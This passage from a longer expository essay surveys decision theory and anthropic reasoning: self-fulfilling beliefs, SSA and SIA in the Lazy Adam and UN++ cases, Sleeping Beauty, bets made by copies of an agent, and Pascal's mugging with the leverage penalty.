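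The post's examples aren't mainly about ability, but the jump is easy to model. Suppose the woman's chance of clearing the stream is 0.2 if her credence that she will clear it is below 0.4, because she slows down at the edge, and 0.8 if her credence is above 0.6, because she commits herself. Her chance rises steadily between these two levels of credence.

| Her credence that she will clear the stream | Her actual chance |
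|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.45 | 0.35 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 |

There are three accurate credences: 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. If she starts at 0.55 and practises, she will succeed about 65% of the time. She will then raise her credence, which improves her chance of success, until both settle at 0.8. If she starts at 0.45, she will succeed about 35% of the time, lower her credence, and end up at 0.2. *FixDT* calls points like 0.2 and 0.8 attractive, because nearby beliefs move towards them, and points like 0.5 repulsive. Two women with equally strong legs could therefore have very different but accurate beliefs about their ability.

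A belief can affect whether it comes true even when only one credence would be accurate. If the woman's chance of jumping the stream were 0.2 + 0.3p, where p is her credence that she will succeed, confidence would help her, but the only accurate credence would be about 0.29. Confidence can also lower the chance of success. If a student studies less when she expects to pass an exam, her chance of passing might be 0.9 − 0.6p. Being 90% sure that she will pass would then reduce her chance to 0.36, and the only accurate credence would be about 0.56. If the stream is too wide for anyone to jump, the woman's chance is zero whatever she believes.

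Löb's theorem also applies to beliefs that make themselves true. *Fixed-Point Theorems and the Ethics of Radical Transparency* (2025) warns that a reasoner of the right kind will accept a claim if it can prove "if I accept this claim, it is correct". If it could prove this about both "I will clear the stream" and "I will fall in", it would accept both and contradict itself. A consistent reasoner of this kind therefore can't prove that both beliefs would make themselves true. FixDT can represent both, because it treats them as alternatives and lets the agent choose.

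In the example of the stream, paying a cost can improve the woman's chance of making the jump without being evidence of her ability. Suppose she hires a coach, which raises her confidence from 0.45 to 0.55. With practice, she will now end up at 0.8 instead of 0.2. CDT can count this as a reason to hire the coach, since her confidence affects the jump. Her credence of 0.8 is accurate even if she knows that she hired the coach to become more confident. By contrast, a man who carries a heavy pack to convince himself that he is strong has to discount the evidence once he remembers his motive.

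She does have to know that a credence of 0.8 would be accurate, and experience may not teach her this. If her credence is 0.2, she sees herself succeed one time in five, which she would see whether more confidence would help her or her chance were 0.2 whatever she believed. *FixDT* notes that this is much like the problem of the untaken ten-dollar bill. An agent can learn attractive fixed points by practising, because beliefs close to them keep getting more accurate, but these fixed points may be bad and the repulsive ones good.

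Deliberately believing that she is a little better than the evidence suggests may not solve this for the woman by the stream, because she may correct for the exaggeration if she remembers it. *FixDT* considers a similar idea for a news network whose forecasts of bank runs help to cause them. The number of runs keeps coming out about 5% higher than the forecast, so honest reporters keep raising their forecasts. The executives tell them to report 10% less than they expect, but viewers who know about the policy can add the 10% back.

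## Self-locating belief and apparent powers

The woman at the stream can affect her jump by becoming more confident. Philosophers also describe agents that seem able to influence things they have no contact with, such as a wild deer or a distant explosion. These agents make a decision that affects how many people will ever live, then treat their own place among those people as evidence of what will happen.

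### Evidence from one's place among observers

In *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, Bostrom and Ćirković discuss two rules for using this kind of evidence. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), an agent should reason as if it were drawn at random from the observers who actually exist in some chosen group, called its reference class. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), it should give more credence to a hypothesis in proportion to the number of observers in its situation that the hypothesis implies. Neither rule implies that the agent was actually picked at random.

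A thought experiment in *Observation Selection Theory* shows how the rules differ. A machine in an otherwise empty world tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the machine creates one man, who has a black beard. If it lands heads, the machine creates two men in separate rooms, one with a black beard and one with a white beard. The men know all this, but the lights are off at first, so they can't see their beards.

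In the dark, SSA gives heads a probability of 1/2. Suppose the lights then come on and a man sees that his beard is black. This was certain if the coin landed tails and had a probability of 1/2 if it landed heads, so his probability of heads falls to 1/3. SIA starts at 2/3, because heads creates twice as many observers, and seeing the black beard then lowers it to 1/2.

SSA's answer of 1/3 depends on including men with white beards in the man's reference class. If the class contains only men who know that their beards are black, every member has a black beard however the coin landed. Seeing his own beard then gives him no evidence about the coin, and his probability of heads stays at 1/2.

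### Lazy Adam

Bostrom (2001), in *The Doomsday argument, Adam & Eve, UN⁺⁺, and Quantum Joe*, tested SSA with a series of thought experiments, which he analyses further in a book chapter, *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption*. In one, Adam and Eve are the only people in the world. They know that if they have a child they will have billions of descendants, and they have a method of conceiving that never fails. Adam is tired of hunting, so they firmly resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave that morning. Ordinarily, the chance of such a deer passing is one in 10,000.

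Suppose that two billion people will ever live if the deer doesn't come, and only Adam and Eve if it does. Adam knows that he is one of the first two people. This is certain if the deer comes. If it doesn't, and his reference class includes everyone who will ever live, SSA gives it a probability of only one in a billion. By Bayes' rule:

P(deer | among the first two) = (0.0001 × 1) / (0.0001 × 1 + 0.9999 × 0.000000001) ≈ 0.99999

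Adam can therefore stay in bed and expect a deer. His reasoning is a version of the doomsday argument. Each of us is roughly the 70 billionth human. That is less surprising if 200 billion humans will ever live than if 200 trillion will, so, by this argument, humanity is more likely to end soon than we thought. Adam's reasoning likewise favors a small population, and he has arranged for the population to stay small only if a deer appears.

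### How the power grows

Adam can try for several deer by resolving to have a child unless a deer appears on each of several mornings. The table shows how many people would have to result from his having a child before he should give even odds to getting every deer. It also shows the probability he should assign to getting every deer if two billion people would result.

| Deer wanted | Ordinary chance of getting them all | Total population needed for even odds | Probability with two billion people |
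|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10⁴ | about 20,000 | 0.99999 |
| 2 | 1 in 10⁸ | about 200 million | 0.91 |
| 3 | 1 in 10¹² | about 2 trillion | 0.001 |
| 10 | 1 in 10⁴⁰ | about 2 × 10⁴⁰ | practically 0 |

Bostrom says that two deer would require at least on the order of ten million offspring. That is about a twentieth of the number needed, and would give Adam only a 5% chance of getting both. His figure for ten deer, 10⁴⁰, is the right order of magnitude, so he probably meant a hundred million for two.

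Planning for too many deer can also make Adam less likely to get the first one. If he plans for three mornings with two billion people at stake, his probability that a deer will come on the first morning is only about 0.001. If he had planned for just one morning, he would have been almost certain that the deer would come.

Adam's inference depends only on the number of observers. Suppose he resolves to fast for a month unless a deer comes. The same number of people will live either way, so he can't infer anything about the deer from his place among them, and the probability that one comes stays at one in 10,000 however much he would suffer. If a machine could instead create two billion people without any hardship to him, resolving to use it unless a deer came would make him as confident of a deer as in the original case. Unlike the employer's inference in Spence's model, Adam's doesn't depend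 on who would find the act too burdensome.

It does depend on whether he can carry out the plan. Suppose there is a one in 100 chance that he is infertile without knowing it. Then the probability that the deer appears is about 0.01, and he should be about 99% sure that he is infertile. The resolution was supposed to give him power over deer, but it is evidence that he lacks an ordinary ability.

Ćirković has defended a similar response to the paradox, according to *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, a paper that supports SIA. On this view, Adam should expect not to have many offspring even if no deer appears. The paper objects that it is just as strange for Adam's expectations about having a child to depend on how many descendants the child would have. Bostrom suspects that more realistic assumptions would make the shifts in probability smaller but no less odd.

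### Expecting the deer without controlling it

Bostrom defends SSA by arguing that Adam has good reason to expect the deer but no power over it. Adam's resolution is evidence that a deer will come, but it doesn't cause the deer to come, just as a falling barometer indicates rain without causing it. EDT would still count this evidence as a reason to make the resolution, as it did with buying the watch.

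Suppose an outside observer, who isn't in Adam's reference class, knows everything Adam knows except what Adam expresses by saying "I am one of the first two people". This observer should still give the deer a probability of one in 10,000. They disagree because they have different information, and at least one will turn out to be wrong.

Bostrom thinks it would be Adam. To work out what would have happened if Adam had made the resolution, Bostrom follows David Lewis and considers the possible world most like ours in its laws and its history up to that moment. In that world, the deer are where they would have been anyway, so almost certainly none comes. Adam can follow this argument but can't use it, because it relies on our knowledge that many people were born after him. If he knew that we would exist, he would be certain that no deer was coming, since he has a child only if none does.

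The comparison with a barometer is weaker than it looks, because low air pressure both makes the barometer fall and tends to bring rain, but nothing similar connects Adam's resolution with the deer's appearance. Bostrom can explain why Adam should expect the two to occur together, but he has no mechanism that would cause this.

Adam might also suspect that he really has a special power. Suppose he begins with a one in a million probability that he can summon deer by wanting them. Bostrom doesn't do this calculation, but under SSA the resolution alone should raise that probability to about 1%, because the power would explain how there could be so few people. The deer's arrival would then barely change the probability. The outside observer would also reach 1%, but only after seeing the deer.

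Bostrom argues that SSA isn't unreliable just because it misleads the first two humans, since any rule for reasoning about probabilities will mislead some people in unusual positions, and theirs is very unusual. He compares their case to that of 100 prisoners who can't see the colour of their own cells, 90 of which are blue and ten red. If the prisoners all follow SSA, they bet on blue and 90 of them win.

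*Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* replies that the problem is Adam's unjustified confidence, not the possibility that he is wrong. Feeling lucky, similarly, doesn't justify a 90% probability that a coin will land heads. The prisoners don't settle the matter either, because there are 100 of them whatever colour their cells are, while Adam is unsure how many people will exist. Bostrom himself says this makes Adam's case more complicated.

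### A world government and the gamma-ray bursts

Bostrom describes a similar plan that people might really carry out without having to be the first two humans. In 2100, an all-powerful and very stable world government called UN++ learns of several possible gamma-ray bursts that may damage human settlements. Each has a 90% chance of happening. UN++ resolves that for every burst that happens, it will build enough space colonies to multiply the total number of humans who ever live by some factor *m*.

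If *m* is 1,000, SSA lowers the probability of each burst from 0.9 to about 0.009. With ten possible bursts, the probability that none of them happens rises from one in ten billion to about 0.91. If all ten happened, UN++ would be committed to multiplying the total population by 10³⁰.

Critics of SSA could argue that we already have the power to set up such a government and make it adopt the plan. If we did so, we would have good reason to expect that the bursts would not happen. It seems to follow that we already have power over gamma-ray bursts, which is absurd.

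Bostrom accepts both premises for the sake of argument but rejects the conclusion. Suppose we never set up UN++. The bursts would then have happened even if we had set it up, although the plan would have convinced us that they wouldn't. An agent can therefore be able to perform an act, and know that the act would be good evidence of some result, without being able to bring about that result.

SSA also gives us reason to think we will never be in this position. If UN++ carried out the plan, either the bursts would fail to occur by an astonishing coincidence or we would be among the first few of an astronomical number of humans. Both are extremely improbable under SSA, so it is also extremely improbable that UN++ will carry out the plan.

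Bostrom also asks whether UN++ should adopt the plan if it could. Under non-causal theories such as EDT, it should if the bursts are bad enough. Under CDT, it should not, unless a long enough series of coincidences counts as causation. In that case, UN++'s choice is evidence of whether it has the power that would make the choice worthwhile, so it should adopt the plan if it expects to and reject it if it expects not to.

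### What Bostrom still finds unacceptable

Although Bostrom thinks SSA doesn't imply paranormal powers, he finds some of its consequences deeply counterintuitive. In one of his thought experiments, a serpent tells Eve that she can sleep with Adam without worrying about pregnancy, because a child would lead to billions of descendants, and she would be very unlikely to find herself among the first two of billions of people. If her ordinary chance of conceiving is 1/2, SSA lowers it to about one in a billion.

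In another case, Joe is the only person in the universe so far. He builds a quantum device with a 10% chance of producing a zero, and connects it to a machine that will make ten thousand clones of him if it produces anything else. Under SSA, Joe should be more than 99.9% sure of a zero. This seems to break the rule that one's credence should match a known physical chance, but Bostrom thinks the rule doesn't apply, because Joe has information about his place among observers that the physical chance doesn't reflect. Bostrom still counts Joe's confidence among the results he would like to avoid.

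He avoids the strange results in *Observation Selection Theory* by letting the reference class depend on context. He replaces observers with observer-moments, which are short stretches of an observer's life. An observer-moment that knows it belongs to the first human may then leave later people out of its class, so Adam can again expect no deer. According to the chapter, this move is optional, and people who can accept the strange results may keep the class of all observers.

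The class can't be as narrow as possible, though. Suppose one theory of a very large universe implies that most observers measure the same physical constants as we do, while another implies that only a few deluded ones do. Our measurements should favour the first theory. But if our class contained only observer-moments with exactly our evidence, our measurements would favour neither theory, because both imply that somebody has that evidence.

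*Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* argues that changing the class also breaks the ordinary rules of probability. Suppose Adam doesn't yet know who he is. He gives probability 0.5 to the first human having no descendants and 0.5 to ten billion people ever living. If he learns that he isn't the first human, he will be certain of the large population. If learning that he is the first would leave him at 0.5, then he already expects his probability for the large population to rise, on average, from 0.5 to about 0.75 once he learns whether he is the first.

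*Observation Selection Theory* answers that Adam loses information as well as gaining it when he finds out who he is, because "I don't know who I am" was true of him before and no longer is. The ordinary rule for updating assumes that an agent only gains information, so this loss leaves room for a different answer. But it doesn't explain why losing this information should cancel the evidence for a small population.

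### How SIA cancels the effect

SIA removes Adam's apparent power without changing the reference class. It first multiplies the probability of each outcome by the number of observers in it, and SSA then multiplies it by the chance of being one of the first two. With N for the total population if no deer comes, the two results are:

Deer: 0.0001 × 2 × 1 = 0.0002

No deer: 0.9999 × N × 2/N = 1.9998

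The probability that the deer appears is 0.0002 / 2, or one in 10,000, whatever the size of N. The same cancellation removes the shifts for Eve, Joe and UN++, and defeats the doomsday argument. The cancellation works because these agents know how early they are. An agent that doesn't know which of several copies it is can still seem to have unusual influence if it combines SIA with EDT.

SIA's drawback is that it lets people settle scientific questions without evidence. Bostrom and Ćirković imagine physicists choosing between two theories that seem equally likely, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. Before they can run a simple experiment to decide between them, a presumptuous philosopher tells them the experiment is unnecessary, because SIA makes the theory with more observers a trillion times as likely.

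The physicist Ken Olum agrees that the philosopher would be right given those starting probabilities, but suggests that a theory might deserve less credence the larger the universe it describes. He compares this to a stranger who asks for a dollar and promises to pay back more tomorrow, whom we should believe less the more he promises. If doubling the size of the universe halves a theory's initial probability, the two effects cancel.

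Bostrom and Ćirković reply with a second pair of theories, in which the universe is the same size but the density of observers differs by a factor of a trillion, so a penalty for size no longer helps. The philosopher bets on the more populous theory and loses when an experiment favors the other one. The experiment gives a misleading result only one time in a million, but he still thinks the other theory has only about a one in a million chance of being true, so he makes the same bet again.

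*Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* defends the philosopher. If worlds with more people are more likely to contain any given person, his existence is ordinary evidence for them. The paper adds that someone who isn't sure of SIA should still take experiments seriously, and that SSA has a similar problem. If archaeologists found strong evidence that quadrillions of people like us lived in prehistoric times, a follower of SSA would have to doubt it, because our being born so late would be surprising.

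The paper also points out that SIA can make an agent confident about past events that led to more people, but not about future ones. This difference doesn't make the philosopher's bets more reasonable, but it matters for an agent judging its own powers, because Adam's plan was supposed to affect a deer that hadn't yet arrived.

### Sleeping Beauty

A related dispute, the Sleeping Beauty problem, concerns a single person who may wake more than once. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her only on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, after erasing her memory of Monday. When she wakes, she doesn't know which day it is. Thirders say her probability of heads should then be 1/3, as SIA implies if one counts wakings as observers. Halfers, including Lewis, say it should still be 1/2.

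*Stunned by Sleeping Beauty* (2024) describes an odd consequence of Lewis's view. If the researchers tell Beauty that it is Monday, her probability of heads should rise to 2/3, because its being Monday was certain if the coin landed heads but had a probability of only 1/2 if it landed tails. The researchers don't need to toss the coin until Monday night, so Beauty can be 2/3 sure that a fair coin will land heads before anyone has tossed it.

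This can make it look as if Beauty controls the coin. Suppose that on Monday she may choose which result will lead to a second waking. Lewis's rule then makes her 2/3 sure that the result she chooses won't happen. If that result would lead to 1,000 wakings in total instead of two, the rule makes her 99.9% sure that it won't happen. The extra wakings play the same role as Adam's descendants, and again it doesn't matter whether they would be unpleasant. Thirders give each result a probability of 1/2 on Monday whatever she chooses.

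*Choosing Beauty* (Friederich 2016, then forthcoming in *Logique et Analyse*) uses a new version of the problem to argue that Lewis's view recommends beliefs that would fit an agent with bizarre causal powers. It proposes that no theory of self-locating belief should do this. This requirement is stricter than Bostrom's defence of Adam, which allows an agent to expect the coincidence as long as it doesn't claim to have caused it. Friederich's book chapter *Puzzles of Self-Locating Belief* (2021) makes a similar argument and avoids the apparent powers by choosing the reference class to fit the background evidence behind the agent's initial probabilities.

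*Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* makes the problem for halfers more extreme. It replaces the coin with a poker game at the end of the first day. The researchers will wake the sleeper infinitely many times unless the game produces ten royal flushes in a row. A halfer who learns that it is the first day should then be certain that the game will produce them.

Halfers can avoid these results by keeping Beauty's probability of heads at 1/2 even after she learns that it is Monday, a position known as double halfing. *Stunned by Sleeping Beauty* calls this position a bit odd too. Beauty would be ignoring news that is more likely after heads than after tails, much like Adam ignoring the news that he was the first human.

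Other halfers may not see Friederich's requirement as a reason to change their minds. In *Four Problems about Self-Locating Belief*, Bradley defends both the halfer position and the doomsday argument, so he already accepts the kind of reasoning that leads Adam to expect his deer. Schwarz thinks the answer to the original problem depends on whether rationality places requirements on how an agent's beliefs change over time. If it does, he finds 1/2 the most plausible answer, but if beliefs need only fit the agent's present evidence, the answer is 1/3.

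## Copies of the agent and claims of unusual influence

An agent may not know how many others are making the same choice. If nine people think exactly alike and face the same decision, they all choose the same way. Each might credit herself with nine times the influence of someone who chooses alone, although she can physically do no more than that person. To work out how much her choice achieves for the resources it uses, she has to decide how many others like her exist and how many of their results to count as effects of her choice.

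### One copy or nine

Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the machine creates one copy of an agent, and if it lands tails, it creates nine copies in identical rooms. The copies know this but can't see each other. They all make the same choice, and each cares only about the total money the copies end up with. The machine offers every copy a bet that wins 1 if the coin landed tails and loses L if it landed heads.

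Someone planning for the copies before the toss would expect a total of ½ × 9 − ½ × L from acceptance, so she would want them to accept if L is less than 9. Copies that use SIA, which weights each outcome by the number of observers in it, each give tails a probability of 0.9. If they also follow EDT, each treats its own acceptance as proof that all the others accept, and so expects 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × L, which is positive whenever L is less than 81.

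At L = 50, the copies would accept a bet that their planner would refuse. Over 1,000 runs, they would win about 4,500 after tails and lose about 25,000 after heads. Critics call this double counting because nine enters the calculation twice, once in the probability of tails and again in the winnings if the coin lands tails.

The table shows the largest loss a copy would accept under each combination of rules. An agent that counts only its own bet follows CDT, since its choice doesn't cause the other copies' choices.

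| Probability of tails | Counts only its own bet (CDT) | Counts every copy's bet (EDT) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (SSA, with only the copies in the reference class) | 1 | 9 |
| 0.9 (SIA) | 9 | 81 |

Two of the four combinations agree with the planner. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, points out that an agent using EDT and SSA generally makes the same choices as one using CDT and SIA, so an observer can't tell from an agent's bets which pair of rules it follows.

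An agent can double count evidence even when it knows how many copies of it exist. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* quotes an example from Paul Christiano, in which an agent is unsure whether a mathematical statement is true and checks it on a calculator that is right 99% of the time. If the calculator shows "true", the agent should apparently be 99% confident and bet accordingly. But suppose the universe contains many copies of the agent, each with its own calculator. If the statement is true, 99% of them see "true", and if it is false, only 1% do. An agent that cares about all the copies' winnings therefore counts 99 times as many bets if the statement is true. It has already used the calculator's answer to reach odds of 99 to 1, so it multiplies those odds by 99 again and bets at 9,801 to 1.

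### When the costs multiply too

If every copy pays the same amount and produces the same thing, and the results simply add up, having more copies makes a gain or loss larger but can't turn a loss into a gain. Suppose each copy can pay 10 to produce something worth 8. One copy would lose 2 by doing this, and nine copies would lose 18. If the product were worth 12, one copy would gain 2 and nine would gain 18. The number of copies mattered in the bet only because the loss came when there was one copy and the gains came when there were nine.

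The number of copies also matters when their efforts combine. Suppose each copy can pull a rope that leads out of its room to the same boulder. Pulling costs 10, moving the boulder is worth 200 to the group, and it takes at least five copies to move it. A single copy would lose 10 by pulling, while nine would gain 110 in total. Someone planning before the toss would want them to pull, since the average result is 50. If one copy were enough and moving the boulder were worth only 40, a single copy would gain 30, but nine would lose 50 in total because eight of the pulls would be unnecessary. The planner would then want them not to pull, since the average result would be −10.

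This work is about bets, not ability, but the boulder example shows how an agent could misjudge its own strength. If the boulder moves every time the agent decides to pull, the agent may conclude that it is very strong. Its decision reliably predicts that the boulder will move, but its own pull supplies only a ninth of the force and could not move the boulder alone. The agent is also likely to underestimate the effort required, because it feels only its own.

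### Choosing without a probability

Armstrong avoids double counting by leaving out the update on one's own existence. His anthropic decision theory (ADT) uses the coin's ordinary probability, what the agent values, and the fact that the copies choose alike. It doesn't specify how confident a copy should be that it is one of many. Its main idea is that an agent should be consistent over time, so a copy should do what an earlier self would have committed all its copies to doing. If the machine creates the copies from nothing, there is no earlier self, so Armstrong adds the principle that how a problem came about shouldn't affect the right choice.

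He applies this to Sleeping Beauty, who wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. At each waking, she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. If she pays x and cares about her total winnings, her earlier self expects:

½ × 2(1 − x) − ½ × x = 1 − 3x/2

She should therefore buy the coupon for anything up to £2/3. If she cares about the average winnings of her wakings, the tails result counts once instead of twice:

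½ × (1 − x) − ½ × x = ½ − x

She should then pay no more than 50p. The limit would be 90p with one copy and 50p with nine, while an agent that double counted would pay almost 99p.

On this view, Beauty can bet like a thirder or a halfer depending on what she values, even if her beliefs about the coin are the same. Selfish copies may bet like either. Armstrong thinks this depends on whether a copy would care about an identical agent that existed in its place.

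The same approach makes the presumptuous philosopher look less strange. Armstrong supposes that a small universe contains one such philosopher and a large universe contains a trillion trillion of them. A selfish philosopher should bet at even odds, because he gains nothing when the others win. One who cares about everyone's total winnings should accept odds of a trillion trillion to one, because in the large universe that many philosophers win or lose together. His willingness to accept those odds therefore doesn't show that he is certain of living in the large universe.

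For agents that aren't identical, Armstrong relies on beliefs that make themselves true. If two agents believe they will make the same choice, and the belief leads them to do so, then they were right. An agent following ADT adopts such a belief about any other agent that would do the same. This can be difficult when the agents want different things, because they may disagree about how to divide the gains. Armstrong doesn't claim that ADT is the ideal decision theory.

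ADT solves the betting problem but gives little help to an agent that wants to know what it can do. A copy can calculate that the coupon is worth 90p without forming an opinion about how many copies exist, but it needs a probability to judge whether the boulder will move when it pulls.

### Keeping both EDT and the update

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* argues that an agent can follow EDT and still update on its place among observers. The strongest argument against doing both is a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look good but together guarantee a loss. The post sets out a version by Briggs. With round numbers, Beauty can make these two bets:

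| | Heads (she wakes once) | Tails (she wakes twice) |
|---|---|---|
| Bet offered on Sunday | +17 | −14 |
| Bet offered at each waking | −19 | +6 each time, so +12 |
| Total | −2 | −2 |

On Sunday, the first bet is worth ½ × 17 − ½ × 14 = 1.5, so she takes it. When she wakes, she gives tails a probability of 2/3 under SIA and counts both wakings under EDT. The second bet then seems to be worth 2/3 × 12 − 1/3 × 19, or about 1.67, so she takes that too and loses 2 overall however the coin lands.

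The post replies that this depends on what Beauty can do on Sunday. If she can commit herself in advance, then under EDT she should commit to taking only the first bet, which avoids a guaranteed loss. If she can't, she has to choose after waking, using the evidence she has then. That evidence favours tails, and what would have looked best on Sunday is no longer relevant. An agent can therefore keep its current beliefs while following a commitment that they wouldn't support.

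This defends Beauty's beliefs better than it defends her bets. If she knows on Sunday that she will take the second bet, refusing the first won't protect her, because the second alone would lose her 3.5 on average. So she would pay someone to stop her from betting when she wakes. The post accepts that she would commit herself in this way if she could, but denies that this shows she is making a mistake when she bets without having done so.

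The post also argues that beliefs shouldn't depend on values or decision theory. Double counting arises only if the agent follows EDT and cares about its copies. If it had to avoid double counting by changing its beliefs, a selfish agent and a generous one with the same evidence would have to disagree about how many copies exist. This objection seems right, because the number of copies doesn't depend on whether the agent cares about them.

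Dropping the update doesn't make EDT safe either. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, constructs a set of bets that he argues guarantees a loss for evidentialists, whether they are halfers or thirders. The argument works if an agent's choice is evidence about what she would do with different but symmetric information, as when two rooms differ only in colour. She then counts the results of people whose existence she had already used as evidence.

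An agent that doesn't update can also count too few others as choosing the way it does. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* describes ten people in separate cubicles. If a coin lands heads, one of them at random gets a red jacket, and if it lands tails, all ten do. Everyone in a red jacket may take a bet that wins 5 after heads and loses 1 after tails. If they all accept, the group wins 5 or loses 10, so they should refuse. But someone who doesn't update on her own red jacket gives heads a probability of ½. If she thinks that only two of the other nine would choose as she does, she calculates ½ × 5 − ½ × 3 = 1 and accepts. If all ten reason this way, the group loses 2.5 on average. If she had updated on her jacket, she would have given heads a probability of 1/11 and refused.

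So whether an agent should leave out the update when it bets depends on how closely its choice is tied to the choices of agents like it. *Sleeping Kelly* (2025) takes a different approach, in which Beauty bets to maximise the growth rate of her wealth (the Kelly criterion) instead of her expected winnings. Her bets before and during the experiment are then consistent, and nobody can make a Dutch book against her. This works for someone who wants her wealth to grow, but an agent that cares about total winnings still needs another rule.

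### Paying to find out who else is choosing

If the strength of the connection matters, an agent might pay to learn about it. Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* considers two agents, Alice and Bob, who can each pay 1 dollar to send the other 3. Neither can observe or predict what the other does, but they may think in similar ways. The value to Alice of sending money depends on how much more likely Bob is to send money if she does than if she doesn't. If this difference is 0.5, she gains 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.50 dollars on average by sending money. If it is 0.1, she loses 0.70 dollars on average.

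Suppose each value is equally likely, and each agent can pay a fee to find out which is correct. If Alice had to choose without knowing, she would expect to lose 0.10 by sending money, so she would keep it. If she finds out first and sends money only when the difference is 0.5, she expects to gain 0.25, so she should pay any fee below that. If she were already 90% sure that the difference was 0.5, the information would be worth only about 0.07. Finnveden concludes that in symmetric cases like this one, agents following EDT will always pay for evidence that is cheap enough and could change their decision.

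The result is stranger when the connections run in only one direction. Finnveden adds a third agent, Carol. Alice's choice may be evidence about Bob's, Bob's about Carol's, and Carol's about Alice's. Each connection has a 50% chance of being perfect and otherwise doesn't exist. Each agent can again pay 1 dollar to send someone 3 dollars, and can check any one connection for 10 cents.

Alice wants Bob to send her money. Her choice may be evidence of his, just as Carol's may be evidence of hers, so she should treat Carol as she wants Bob to treat her. Sending Carol money without checking anything is worth 0.50 to Alice. If she first checks whether her choice is evidence of Bob's, and sends money only if it is, this falls to 0.15, because Bob will apply the same test and may find that his choice is not evidence of Carol's. If she instead checks whether Carol's choice is evidence of her own,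 she expects 0.90, because Bob will then check whether Alice's choice is evidence of his and send her the money whenever it is.

In this case, an agent benefits from learning who can influence it, but not from learning whom it can influence. Finnveden calls the conclusion "quite wild" and remains puzzled by it.

An agent that investigates its influence in this way shouldn't count its own choice as evidence. If Alice has already decided to send money, the probability that she sends it is 1 whatever Carol does. Carol would then seem to have no influence over her, and Alice would lose her reason to cooperate. Evidence that doesn't result from Alice's choice may raise or lower her estimate of Carol's influence, but on average it leaves the estimate unchanged.

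### Saving a vast number of lives for five dollars

Copies can make an agent's choice matter more than it first appears to. Someone may also tell an agent that it has enormous influence. In an example that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls Pascal's mugging, a stranger claims that our world is a computer simulation he controls, and offers to save a huge number of people if you give him five dollars. You think he is almost certainly lying, but if the number is large enough, even a tiny probability that he is honest seems to make paying worthwhile.

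Yudkowsky (2013), in *Pascal’s Muggle*, explains why the usual preference for simple theories doesn't solve this. This preference halves a theory's prior probability for each extra bit needed to describe it. If the stranger offers to save 10¹⁰⁰ lives, a 333-bit description is enough to bring the expected number saved below one. But he could offer to save a googolplex of lives (1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros). That number is easy to describe, so the promised benefit grows much faster than the complexity of the claim.

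The economist Robin Hanson suggested a different penalty, based on how rare it must be for one person to affect many others. Suppose each person's fate depends on a single decision by one person. Then at most one person in a population of N can decide the fate of all N, so someone picked at random has at most a 1/N chance of being that person. If up to ten people can share responsibility and up to ten decisions can determine each fate, the limit becomes 100/N. Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty.

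With this penalty, the stranger gains nothing by promising more. If he raises N from a million to a billion, the probability that you can affect that many people falls by the same factor, so the expected number of lives saved stays at about one. Five dollars for one life would still be a bargain, so Yudkowsky combines the leverage penalty with the usual complexity penalty. For example, if the stranger's story takes 30 extra bits to describe, the five dollars save only about a billionth of a life on average.

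A low price can make the claim more suspicious, even though price isn't part of the leverage penalty. Millions of people could afford five dollars. If they could all have saved the same N people, your payment would rarely have determined whether those people were saved. If only you could have saved them, that needs an explanation. An agent told that it can achieve something enormous at almost no cost should therefore doubt the claim before concluding that it is powerful.

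### Can evidence overcome the penalty?

Yudkowsky mainly objects that the penalty can make an agent ignore overwhelming evidence. Suppose the stranger tears open the sky and shows you the machinery that runs the simulation. To overcome a prior of one in a googolplex, you would need more than 10¹⁰⁰ bits of evidence. At a million bits a second, your eyes would take in about 3 × 10¹⁵ bits in a century. A brain malfunction that produced the whole experience would always be more likely than the stranger's claim.

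The same reasoning could lead a physicist to reject a good theory. In Yudkowsky's example, a colleague finds simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the observations. But if the equations are correct, our descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex of people, whose existence would depend on what we do now. The physicist therefore concludes that they must be wrong.

One reply is that the agent can act on evidence without being convinced by it. Suppose what you see in the sky is a billion times more likely if the stranger is honest. With the leverage penalty alone, your probability that he is honest rises from 1/N to a billion divided by N. Multiplying that by N lives gives an expected billion lives saved, so you pay. Your willingness to pay depends on the strength of the evidence, not on how many lives he promised. Yudkowsky finds this better than ignoring the sky,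 but is uneasy about an agent that hands over the money while almost certain that it will do no good.

Yudkowsky prefers a second reply, which is that an agent with limited time to think can't work out all its prior probabilities correctly. If it sees strong evidence for something it considered practically impossible, it should suspect that it got the prior wrong. This goes beyond Bayes' rule, which takes the prior as given. Yudkowsky adds that the agent must actually see the evidence. Otherwise the stranger could ask it to imagine the sky opening, point out that it would believe him then, and argue that it must already give his claim a reasonable probability.

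*What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* argues that giving very low prior probabilities to enormous effects is the most promising way to explain why it is rational to refuse the stranger. It concedes that an agent with such a prior may still take some long-shot gambles, and that later evidence may lead it to take others.

For less extreme numbers, ordinary evidence is enough. Yudkowsky supposes that the part of the universe we can reach could support 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that its future depends on the roughly 10¹¹ humans who have lived so far. The leverage penalty gives this hypothesis a prior probability of about 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming that takes only 226 bits of evidence, and looking around a room provides far more. This works only if the experience is rare enough. If only people on the early Earth have experiences like yours, having them is strong evidence that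 you are one of those people.

### Living at an influential time

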